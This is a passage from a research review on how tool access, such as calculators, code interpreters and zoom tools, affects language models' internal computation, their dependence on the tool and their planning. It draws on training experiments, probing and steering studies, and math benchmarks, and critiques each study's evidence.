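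ReTool could already run code before this stage, so the 40% is the difference between a model that used the interpreter and one that used it more and better. Reinforcement learning may also have cut text unrelated to calculation. Separating the two effects would require the text-only model's response lengths over the same training.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) compares the same models with and without code execution. In the task, a hidden formula combines many small logical terms. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and it has to identify the next term. It must first cancel the effect of the known terms in every row. With 31 known terms, about half of which are active in a given row, this takes roughly 500 small calculations.

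Without tools, Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters did little better than chance at this depth, but with code execution, the versions trained to reason at length were mostly right. The interpreter clearly did work that the models could not do reliably in writing. When Koplow and colleagues left a successful program in the context but turned execution off for the next term, accuracy was at most 0.4%.

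With the tool, token use rose by up to about 35% in the 4-billion-parameter models, which needed several calls to get their programs right, but often fell in the 30-billion-parameter models. These totals include text the models read as well as text they wrote, and the models reread the earlier text at every call, so the totals understate the drop in what the models wrote. Koplow and colleagues say shorter reasoning kept overall token use similar despite this rereading.

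### What counts of calls and tokens leave out

A model that writes 4,000 fewer tokens runs fewer forward passes, but the token count doesn't measure what the network computes in each remaining pass. While a model writes `93 + 39` for an interpreter, the neurons that perform addition could be inactive, or they could already have computed 132. The program and the response length would be the same in both cases.

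A model's text probably doesn't show everything it computes. In the case that Anthropic traced, Claude Opus 4.6 had computed 491 before it called the tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes can detect a model's decision to call a tool before it writes the reasoning that appears to lead to that decision. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports altering a model's activations at a single point when it was about to answer directly. The model then answered correctly more often than it did with the written reasoning from which the alteration was derived, and it used far fewer tokens. The experiment didn't change the model's weights, so a drop in written reasoning doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in internal computation.

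No published study appears to have compared a model's arithmetic circuits before and after it learned to use a tool, or to have tested systematically whether the result of a calculation can already be decoded before the call. Sun et al. and Cheng et al. trained their probes to predict whether the model needed a tool, not what the tool would return. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes earlier probing work as mostly about whether to call a tool or whether the attempt will fail. It examines which capabilities a request requires. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the circuit that starts a call but doesn't examine the calculation that the call replaces.

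The closest comparison of circuits before and after training is *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studied models trained on mathematics, without tools, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some attention heads that hardly mattered in the original model became critical after training. Such training can therefore reorganize the circuits a model reasons with. This makes it plausible that tool training does too, which could either increase or reduce the model's internal computation.

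Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could take a model before and after tool training, have both versions write the same sums for an interpreter, and stop them just before the call. Switching off the 28 neurons that do most of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B would not help at that point, because the interpreter would still return the right total. Probing the activations for the total would be more useful, but a linear probe could appear to find a sum that the model never computed. Addition is linear, so if the activations hold the two operands in a simple linear form, the probe could add them itself. Products, or the last digit of a sum, would be safer targets.

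Even if a probe succeeds, *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that the model's later layers may be unable to use the information the probe recovers. Researchers would therefore also have to replace the suspected internal result with a different one and see whether the model's behaviour changes, for example whether it starts to flag a correct tool output as possibly wrong.

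## Whether failure without the tool shows a lost ability or a lost habit

Kumar and colleagues took the tools away from their trained models but had no copy trained without tools for comparison. Students on a Stanford course made that comparison in a small experiment, training copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Without a calculator, the copy that had always had one during reinforcement learning got 3.6% of its attempts right, compared with 36.8% for the copy trained without one.

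At face value, constant access to a calculator reduced the model's score by 90%. The model may have lost the ability to do the arithmetic, or it may have lost only the habit of doing it without the tool and kept calling a calculator that no longer returned results.

### A calculator that stops answering

The starting model never called a calculator, so the students first fine-tuned it on 4,900 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, each with at least one calculator call. They then trained three copies with 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One copy had no calculator, one always had it, and one gradually lost access to it. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a well-formed wrong answer earned 0.1. The students excluded the calculator's results from the loss, as most current systems do.

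For the third copy, the chance that the calculator worked in a given attempt at step $t$ of $T$ was

$$p(t) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{\tfrac{2}{3}T}\right)$$

The calculator therefore worked in every attempt at the start, in about half of them at step 33, and in none from step 67 onward. The model could still write a call when the calculator was off, but it received no result.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

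| Training | Tested without calculator: pass@1 | Tested without calculator: pass@8 | Tested with calculator: pass@1 | Tested with calculator: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calculator | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.484 | 0.615 |
| Constant calculator | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.543 | 0.721 |
| Calculator gradually withdrawn | 0.368 | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.643 |
| No calculator, no fine-tuning on tool use | 0.553 | 0.729 | 0.588 | 0.724 |

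The students conclude that the model failed because its behaviour collapsed, not because it lost the ability. With the calculator, the constant-access copy still solved more than half of the puzzles. Without it, about two thirds of its attempts still contained at least one calculator call, even though the prompt didn't describe the calculator. In one attempt, the model repeated a call about 130 times and ran out of tokens without giving an answer.

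Calls to a missing tool are not always a sign of dependence. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that models invented more tool calls after reinforcement learning on GSM8K without tools. But in the Countdown experiment, the other two copies made no calls in 800 attempts each, so constant access must have either created the habit or preserved it.

The habit probably doesn't explain the whole collapse, because the constant-access copy did badly even when it didn't call the calculator. About a third of its attempts contained no call. If those attempts had been as good as those of the copy trained without a calculator, they alone would have brought pass@1 to about 0.125. Even if every correct answer came from that third, only about 11% of those attempts succeeded. They may have been on harder puzzles, or failed for another reason connected with the habit, such as leaving out the final answer.

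The students' example of the repeated call is also weaker evidence than they suggest. The puzzle was to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. The model repeatedly called the calculator with 73 − 49 − 41 and then wrote 17 itself. The students say it had found the correct value and only failed to finish. But 73 − 49 − 41 is −17, and the solution is 49 + 41 − 73, so the model may have copied the target from the question.

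Pass@8 can't distinguish a lost ability from a lost habit either, because both could produce about the same score. If nine in ten attempts got stuck in calculator calls and the rest were as good as those of the copy trained without a calculator, pass@8 would be roughly 0.23. It would also be roughly 0.23 if the model's arithmetic had become so poor that its chance of solving a given puzzle in one attempt was a tenth of that copy's. The observed score was 0.212. A score well above zero does show that some ability remains, but not how much.

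This was a course project with one training run per condition and 50 test puzzles. The gap between 0.036 and 0.368 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of puzzles, but another training run might not have fallen into the same loop.

### Damage from fine-tuning, and gradual withdrawal

The last row of the table shows a loss that came before any reinforcement learning with the calculator. A copy that skipped the fine-tuning on tool use and then trained without a calculator reached 0.553, so the fine-tuning had lowered the score by about 18 points, and 100 steps of training did not restore them. The students attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The calls themselves may not have caused the loss, since the model was also imitating the style of a much larger one.

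A second set of runs supports this. The students fine-tuned the small model on 865 of its own solutions, all of which also contained calls. Tested without a calculator, the three copies scored between 0.551 and 0.579, and the copy with constant access did best. But these copies rarely used the calculator, making at most 0.22 calls per attempt. The runs therefore show that having a calculator available does no harm to a model that rarely uses it, but leave open how regular use would affect a model that hadn't first gone through the damaging fine-tuning.

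Gradual withdrawal avoided the collapse. The third copy's average reward also rose, from 0.420 when the calculator was gone to 0.485 near the end of training. The students take this as a sign that the model was absorbing the arithmetic. The rise shows that the model was improving without the calculator, but the copy that had never had one reached exactly the same pass@1, so early access gave no measurable advantage. The difference in pass@8 (0.650 against 0.602) is well within the margin of error.

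The copy whose calculator was gradually withdrawn kept only about a quarter of the pass@8 benefit of having a calculator at test time, although the students say it kept most of the benefit. When all three copies had the calculator, constant access raised pass@8 from 0.615 to 0.721, while gradual withdrawal raised it to 0.643. At pass@1 there was almost no benefit.

### A bad habit beside an intact ability

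Taking the tool away may even help a model if its only problem is a bad calling habit. *PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with a zoom tool and a Python interpreter. After fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions, three quarters of which contained at least four tool calls, one version of the model scored 43.5% with the tools and 63.5% without them.

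Reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward largely removed the habit. The share of attempts with a tool call fell from 50.6% to 5.4%, and accuracy rose to 66.2% with the tools and 68.9% without. In an idealized model of such training, Hu and colleagues derive how quickly the share of attempts that call a tool, $I$, changes:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1-I)\,(C-D)$$

Here $C$ is the accuracy of attempts that call a tool, and $D$ is the accuracy of those that don't. If half of all attempts call a tool and these are 20 percentage points less accurate than the rest, $I$ initially falls at a rate of 0.05 per unit of training time. If they are more accurate, $I$ rises. In Countdown, a working calculator would probably make them more accurate, so the same reward would have strengthened the habit of calling the tool.

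By the same derivation, $D$ rises too, because reward also shifts probability towards correct attempts among those that use no tool. The equations therefore don't predict that a model gets worse without the tool, and a collapse like the one in Countdown must come from something they leave out. They treat the probability of each attempt as if it could change independently, but in a real network all attempts share the same weights. They also assume that the model is tested in the same situation it was trained in, but the constant-access copy had never practised with the calculator off.

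Practice without tools may explain why the vision-language model still performed well without them. A quarter of its fine-tuning solutions used no tool, whereas every Countdown fine-tuning solution included a tool call. But the two experiments differ in model size and task, and Hu and colleagues did not train a copy without tools for comparison, so they could have missed a modest loss.

### When the tool supplies detail

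Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, compared training with and without a tool on a larger scale. They trained two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion, on about 15,000 questions about images. The models could call a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image, and the reward depended only on the final answer. Throughout training, the researchers tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks, most of them about small details in large images.

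They split the change in a model's accuracy with the tool into two parts:

$$A_{\text{with}}(t) - A_{\text{with}}(0) = \big[A_{\text{without}}(t) - A_{\text{without}}(0)\big] + \big[G(t) - G(0)\big]$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are accuracy with and without the tool, and $G$ is the difference between them. The first bracket is the improvement in accuracy without the tool, and the second is the change in how much accuracy the tool adds.

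During training, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 41.9% to 65.4% with the tool and from 48.4% to 63.4% without it. Of the 23.4-point gain with the tool, 15 points matched the improvement without it. The other 8.4 points came from a change in the tool's effect, which lowered the score by 6.4 points before training and raised it by 2 points afterwards. Qwen3-VL, which had used this tool in its original training, improved by 16.3 points without the tool but only 13 with it, so the tool became less useful. Counting both rises and falls throughout training, changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the change in Qwen2.5-VL's score and 22% of the change in Qwen3-VL's.

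To explain the tool-induced part, Ma and colleagues divide $G$ into two gain terms and two harm terms. They call the tool's description in the prompt its schema. In this example with invented numbers, a model answers 100 questions, first without the tool and then with it available.

| Result without the tool | Model calls the tool | Model does not call the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 40 questions wrong | 20 questions, 8 now right (call gain) | 20 questions, 2 now right (schema gain) |
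| 60 questions right | 20 questions, 3 now wrong (call harm) | 40 questions, 1 now wrong (schema harm) |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 60 + 8 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 66%. Each of the four changes is a product of three rates. For example, the call gain of 8 points is the share of questions the model fails alone (0.4), times how often it calls the tool on them (0.5), times how often those calls lead to a right answer (0.4).

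Training mainly reduced the harm from tool use. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on a question it could answer alone, it got the question wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterwards. For Qwen3-VL, the rate fell from 15.7% to 6.8%. The models improved much less at using the tool to answer questions they failed alone, although those questions also became harder on average as the models learned to solve the easier ones without it.

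The two harm terms help distinguish habit from ability. They count questions that the same weights answer correctly without the tool, so the errors must come from how the model responds to the tool or its description. A score with the tool therefore can't show what a model has lost, which has to be measured by comparing its tool-free score with a control.

Ma and colleagues ran that control by giving both models the same training without the tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. On average over training, the scores differed by less than two points, so access to the tool during training had little effect on tool-free accuracy.

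This result may not carry over to calculators, because a zoom tool supplies visual detail, while a calculator does arithmetic. If a model's image encoder has blurred a street sign beyond reading, no amount of practice will let the model read it, whether or not it trained with a zoom tool. But a question that asks for a sum contains everything needed to work it out.

### Detail the model already has

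Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, tested this distinction with several visual tools. They took questions that a model answered correctly only when shown a tool's output, then reran the tool on each image at the resolution the model receives. If the new output still led to the right answer, the model could in principle have done the tool's work from its own input. Otherwise, the tool was supplying information missing from that input.

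They then trained the same starting model with and without tools, four times each, and tested both versions without tools. They measured the share of questions that the tool-trained version solved and the other version failed. This share peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14% on questions where the tool only processed information the model already had, but stayed at about 2% on questions where the tool supplied missing information. Raising the image resolution for these questions made them nearly as learnable as the others.

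This suggests that a model can absorb some of what a tool computes even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. But the 14% is not a net gain, because it counts the questions on which the tool-trained version did better and leaves out those that only the version trained without tools solved. The 2% gives some idea of how often the versions differ by chance, but chance differences may be more common on questions the model is capable of solving.

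Cui and colleagues built a training method on this finding. It withdraws tools gradually, as the Countdown students did, but it also rewards the model for predicting what the missing tool would have returned. When the software withholds a tool, the model writes the expected output itself and reasons from it. Meanwhile the software runs the real tool out of the model's sight, and the reward becomes

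$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta R_{\text{match}}$$

where $R_{\text{match}}$ measures how closely the prediction agrees with the real output and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. AlphaZero's policy learned from its search in a similar way, by predicting the result. In Countdown, a call to the missing calculator brought no correction at all.

Cui and colleagues report that their final model, without tools, outperformed most of the tool-using models they compared it with across 13 benchmarks. Besides gradually withdrawing the tool, they also fine-tuned the model on solutions that a much larger model organized, and trained it to imitate the answers it gives when it can see the tool's output. The result therefore doesn't show how much gradual withdrawal contributed.

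### The way the tool is removed

Ma and colleagues also showed that a model's scores can vary widely depending on how researchers take away its tool. In one test they removed both the tool and its description, and in another they left the description in the prompt but forbade the model to use the tool. They apparently made this comparison before any reinforcement learning, since the tool-free scores match those at the start of training.

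| Model | Tool available, % correct | Tool and description removed, % correct | Tool described but forbidden, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 61.2 | 53.0 | 40.0 |

Forbidding the tool but leaving its description in place lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 points for Qwen3-VL, compared with removing the description. Taking the tool away from Qwen3-VL therefore lowers its accuracy by 8 points if the description is removed too and by 21 if it stays. On one benchmark, VStar, the losses are 7 and 33 points. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from a difference in ability. Qwen3-VL, which had trained with the tool before, lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL when the tool was described but forbidden, although the two models differ in other ways as well.

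Koplow and colleagues removed a tool partway through a task. After a model had found one term of the hidden formula by running code, they told it that it could not run any more code and asked for the next term. The earlier program stayed in the context. The model made a first prediction and could revise it three times. Over these attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 0.2% to zero, and the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 0.4%.

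This result is weak evidence of complete dependence, because the models scored about as well as random guessing would. A guess is right one time in 220, or 0.45%, so guessing would produce two or three correct answers in 500 trials, and the models produced at most two. They also scored close to chance on formulas this long when they had no tools from the start, so they had almost no ability to lose. Koplow and colleagues designed the test to check whether the benefit came from running code or merely from writing it, and it does that well. They did not train the models with the tool, so the test doesn't show what such training does.

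Shorter formulas would be more useful for detecting a loss. Two larger commercial models were given 15 known terms and no tools. Sol 5.6 found the next term in 10 of 10 trials, and Opus 4.8 found it in 6 of 10. If a model that starts at that level scored near zero after training with an interpreter, the drop would be evidence of a loss.

### Telling the two apart

The simplest additional test would be for the Countdown students to block their constant-access copy's calls, as Schick and colleagues did with Toolformer. If its score rose from 3.6% to nearly 37%, habit would explain the low score. If the score stayed low, both explanations would remain possible, because the model might still write as if a result were about to arrive. Results were also poor in attempts without any call, which suggests that blocking calls would not fully restore the score.

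Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, took an image model that could already use a zoom tool and trained it further on questions about spatial relationships. With the tool available, the model gradually stopped using it, from about 20% of attempts to about 2%, and its accuracy reached 59.2%. In an otherwise identical model, they blocked the tags that trigger the tool, throughout both training and testing, and accuracy reached 58.1%. They take the difference as a sign that early use of the tool helped the model learn, but it is small enough that another pair of training runs might not reproduce it. Because the blocked model had all of this training to adapt, the result doesn't show what happens when a model that relies on its tool suddenly loses it.

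Brief retraining without the tool would be more informative. If the constant-access copy still has the skill, it should recover within a few steps. But recovery alone would prove little, because the copy without a calculator reached 36.8% after 100 steps from the same fine-tuned model. The students would have to compare how quickly the constant-access copy and that fine-tuned model reach 36.8%. They could also retrain on puzzles with very small numbers and test on larger ones. This could restore the habit of finishing a solution unaided, but it would teach little of the arithmetic the test requires.

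A plain arithmetic quiz would avoid much of this difficulty. A Countdown attempt can fail because the model picks a poor combination of numbers, makes an arithmetic mistake, or never states its answer. A quiz question such as 73 − 49 − 41 tests only the arithmetic. The copies might also differ less in arithmetic than their Countdown scores suggest. The students present one successful solution as an example of absorbed arithmetic, but in it the copy whose tool was gradually withdrawn writes that 44 × 19 is 876, when it is 836. The mistake didn't affect the outcome because both numbers are far above the target of 98.

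Probes could test whether the model still computes results that it fails to write. When the constant-access copy writes 44 × 19 as a call to the missing calculator, its activations might already contain 836, or at least the final digit. If they contain either, and replacing that internal value changes what the model writes next, the model can still calculate and is failing at a later stage, as Llama 3.1 8B often did on the month questions.

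If the probe finds nothing, researchers again have to use the copy trained without a calculator as the baseline. A model with 0.5 billion parameters may have learned to multiply two-digit numbers only in written steps, never in a single forward pass. In that case, neither copy would represent the product at the point being probed. Researchers would have to let both copies write out the steps and probe for the smaller results each step requires, such as 4 × 9 = 36.

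## Whether handing over calculation also hands over search

Arithmetic is only part of solving a problem, whether or not a model loses the ability to do it. We can separate three jobs: calculating (carrying out a specified calculation), enumerating (going through a set of candidates) and choosing (deciding what to calculate or enumerate, and by what criterion). As in the delivery-van example, a calculator can do only the first job, and a Python interpreter can do only the first two.

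### Six consecutive integers

One competition problem is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The set from 6 to 11 works, because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 110 = 10 × 11. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) includes a solution by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a Python interpreter.

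The model called the smallest number $n$ and began with algebra. It assumed that the largest product was $(n+4)(n+5)$ and tried the three ways of pairing the other four numbers. Only one gave a whole number, $n = 6$. It then wrote a program that tried all 15 ways of forming three pairs for each $n$ up to some limit. The program returned the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model concluded that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

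The model described each set by its smallest member, worked out which pairings to try, and chose a value of $n$ at which to stop. The interpreter did the calculation and enumeration.

The answer is right, but nothing in the solution justifies the stopping point. One more idea would have. In the case that gave $n = 6$, the two smaller products together exceed the largest one by

$$n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2) - (n+4)(n+5) = n^2 - 3n - 18 = (n-6)(n+3)$$

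This excess is positive for every $n$ above 6, and every other pairing makes it larger. So no set that starts above 6 can work, and the program has to check only six starting numbers, or 90 pairings. The same loop would then complete a proof, which it could not do without this bound, because even a loop up to a million would not rule out a larger solution.

### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this kind of failure tool-induced myopia. Access to a tool narrows the model's reasoning to what the tool can compute, so the model may, for instance, offer a numerical sweep in place of a proof. Using code for a precise calculation does not count if the model also gives the derivation. The definition covers only cases where the model calls the tool correctly and the code runs without errors.

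The PYMATH dataset measures the failure using 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python useful but not sufficient. In a check on 40 problems, both human annotators agreed with about three quarters of GPT-5's "useful but not sufficient" labels, so a program alone may be enough for some of the problems.

They ran seven models on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a code interpreter. They measured the accuracy of the final answers and how many steps of a reference solution each model left out. They also had GPT-5 compare the two solutions to a problem and pick the one with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic.

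| Model | Accuracy without tool, % | Accuracy with tool, % | Steps left out without tool, % | Steps left out with tool, % | Comparisons won by the solution with tool, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
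| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 40.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |

On average, accuracy rose by 5.5 points with the interpreter, while the written reasoning got slightly worse. But for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which gained the most accuracy, the judge preferred the solutions written with the tool. Claude Opus 4 used the interpreter on 99.8% of the problems, so heavy use does not always make a solution look worse to the judge. However, a separate model that grades individual steps scored Claude Opus 4's solutions much lower with the tool (57.8%) than without it (77.9%).

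The types of error changed more consistently. In nearly every model, arithmetic errors became rarer with the interpreter, while faulty logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common.

Solutions with more tool calls also tended to have weaker reasoning, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute to reliance on the tool. But harder problems probably lead to more calls and are also harder to reason through properly, so the calls may not be the cause of the weaker reasoning. Difficulty could also explain the omitted steps. The models solved more problems with the interpreter, and if the additional ones were harder than the rest, their solutions would have more gaps anyway.

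GPT-4.1 reasoned better when one added sentence told it to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions to the old ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that the model reached without an interpreter. Since the weights had not changed, the model could already write somewhat better derivations than it had been writing. The drop in accuracy is small, about 19 problems in 1,000, but it suggests that numerical sweeps had supplied some of the correct answers.

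Models can therefore move enumeration into code, sometimes with a large gain in accuracy, but this does not show that they also hand over the choice of approach. The interpreter ran only what the models wrote, and the errors that became more common are mostly errors of choice, in which the model picks a strategy that cannot work or treats a sweep of cases as a proof. The judge also saw only the written solution, and the model may have worked out some of the missing steps internally.

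### Why a readable decision is not a search

A model also has to choose whether to call a tool at all, and researchers can detect signs of that choice inside the network. Sun and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a tool was needed, and these reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, that a probe ranks correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.

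Those probes detect whether the model needs a tool, not whether it decides to call one, but Sun and colleagues also used them to influence that decision. If the probe predicted that the model didn't need a tool, their software began the model's reply with a sentence stating that the model could solve the task directly. Otherwise, the software began the reply with a sentence stating that the model needed a tool. With Qwen3-4B, this cut tool calls by 38%, while accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%.

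*Therefore I am. I Think* examines the decision to call a tool in two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On both benchmarks, a probe applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9. This early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether this signal affects what the model does. They subtracted the average activations before replies without a tool call from the average before tool calls. They then added this difference to the model's activations to encourage a call, or subtracted it to discourage one. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they were encouraging or discouraging calls, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

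In one example, a user asks for a song, but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replies that it cannot play music. With the vector added, it reasons that the user must want the volume set to 100 and calls the tool. A model can therefore write reasoning that justifies a choice that has another cause. But the researchers applied the vector both before and throughout the response, so the reversals do not prove that the early signal alone determines the decision.

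None of this is evidence of search. An engineer can also read a spam filter's decision from its internal scores and reverse it by changing them, but the filter doesn't compare plans. To search, a model would have to consider the results of calling the tool and of not calling it, then pick the better one. It could instead have learned a direct association between long numbers and calling the calculator. A probe that detects only the decision cannot distinguish between these two processes.

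The choice between tools may depend partly on such associations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over two or three sample requests for each tool and matched new requests to the nearest average. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the activations switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. But a separate text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did, so much of the signal may be the request's topic. A question about the weather in Tokyo resembles other questions about the weather, and a model can use that resemblance without comparing 15 tools. Topic doesn't explain everything, though, because Wu and colleagues could also switch calls between airline tools, which share a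 topic, in about half of the pairs.

Better evidence of search would resemble the signs of look-ahead in Leela. Researchers would have to show that the model's activations represent two courses of action at once, with an estimate of how well each would turn out, and that changing one estimate changes the decision.

### Strategies too long to write out

Tools also give a model more strategies to choose from. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, compare a program with the same procedure written out in words. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens. Checking them in writing takes at least ten million. They define a strategy as feasible for a model $M$ with a budget of $B$ tokens as follows:

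$$[y] \in \mathrm{supp}_B(M) \iff \exists\, y' \in [y]:\; M(y' \mid x) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{cost}(y') \le B$$

Here $[y]$ is the set of all transcripts that solve problem $x$ with the same algorithm as $y$, $M(y' \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces transcript $y'$, and the cost counts every token, including the tool's input and output. A strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of carrying it out within the budget.

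Tools provably widen the range of feasible strategies. A model can ignore its interpreter, so every strategy that is feasible in text remains feasible. And for any token budget, some problem is large enough that writing out the steps would exceed the budget, while a program that solves it would still fit.

This result is about strategies, and a model without the tool may solve the same problem with a shorter one. An example that Lin and Xu print shows how. A polygon has $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of a different length $b$, and its corners lie on a circle of radius $a + b$. For how many pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist? The model reasoned in writing that the angles the sides span at the centre must add up to a full turn. With $x = a/(a+b)$, this gives

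$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

for some $x$ between 0 and 1 other than ½. The model could not solve the equation by algebra, so it wrote a program that took all 10,000 pairs and checked whether the difference between the two sides changes sign. The program returned 940, which is correct. Even at 20 tokens per pair, writing out these checks would take 200,000 tokens, about 12 times the limit in Lin and Xu's experiments.

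A person can get the same answer with far less work. At $x = 0$, the left side is greater than π only if $n$ is more than 6. At $x = 1$, it is greater only if $m$ is more than 6, and at $x = ½$ only if $m + n$ is at least 13. A solution exists if the left side minus π has a different sign at $x = ½$ than at one or both ends. This happens for 30 pairs with $m + n$ up to 12 and 910 pairs with a larger sum, for a total of 940. A full proof must also rule out pairs for which the sign changes twice between these points, but there are none. With the interpreter, the model could therefore succeed with a less clever plan.

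Lin and Xu also measured the benefit by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B with an interpreter on 10,000 problems, then testing it on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad questions. With one attempt per problem, the model with the tool solved 51.3%, compared with 35.9% for the text-only model. With 256 attempts per problem, the figures were 82.0% and 68.4%. The text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B without further training, so the reinforcement learning may account for part of the difference.

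Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suits a standard algorithm, to find out whether the tool helps only where one applies. On the least suitable problems, the model with the tool still scored about nine points higher than the model without it after 256 attempts. They take this as a sign that the interpreter is more than a calculator. But they graded only final answers, so some of these successes could have come from the kind of numerical checking that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe.

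### What remains for internal search

How much outside computation reduces the need for internal search depends on the task. Handing over arithmetic reduces it very little, since addition is not a search. Handing over enumeration may reduce it somewhat, but the enumerations that models give to an interpreter are often far too large for the network to do internally. A current model is unlikely to be able to check 10,000 polygons in a forward pass, so without the interpreter it would have to write out the checks or find a shorter argument. If models do search internally, they more plausibly consider only a few candidates, and writing a program to check so few may not be worth the effort.

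The model still has to choose a plan, and a tool can make that choice more or less important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without a tool gets the right answer 20% of the time with a good plan, because it often makes mistakes carrying the plan out, and never with a poor one. A good plan is then worth 20 percentage points. With an interpreter, good plans succeed 90% of the time. If poor plans still fail, a good plan is now worth 90 points, and training more strongly favors whatever produces good plans, as in the toy model when outside help makes each internal bit worth more. If the interpreter can also check every case, so that even poor plans succeed 80% of the time, a good plan is worth only 10 points.

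The polygon problem is one such rescue. So is the six-integer problem if the reward depends only on the outcome, because the sweep earns the same reward with or without the bound that would complete the proof. Good planning should matter more when there are too many cases for a program to check, or when the reward requires a valid proof. We cannot tell from Lin and Xu's scores which effect is stronger overall, since accuracy would rise whether tools made good planning more valuable or compensated for poor planning.

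### Choosing by rule of thumb

Even if training rewards good choices, a model may not need internal search to make them. For example, it may have learned from many worked solutions that a question about pairs of numbers up to 100 calls for two nested loops. It could then go straight from the wording of the problem to a plan without comparing alternatives.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Before they began numerical sweeps, the weaker models in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' study often wrote stock phrases such as "let's check more values systematically", which sounds more like habit than the result of comparing plans. Zeng and colleagues found that tool calls matched need poorly, which also fits, because a model that compared the likely results should have called the interpreter most where it helped most. Neither observation rules out an inaccurate internal comparison.

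Hubinger and colleagues expected rules of thumb to become inadequate as tasks grow more varied, and tools widen the range of tasks a model can attempt. But a model that has no rule for a problem can still search in its written reasoning, with the tool's help. In another of Lin and Xu's examples, the model has to find the largest constant that satisfies a condition on two cubic equations. It gets √3 from a simple case, has the interpreter compute the roots for several other cases, finds none that contradicts √3, and then tries to prove it algebraically. The model chooses each case in its written reasoning, after seeing the result of the last one.

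The model may still compare several cases internally before it writes one down. But if it can try a plan with a few lines of code, comparing plans in advance is less useful. Lin and Xu trained one version of their model with an incentive to call the interpreter early. This version wrote less planning before it began testing ideas, making its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. It ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.
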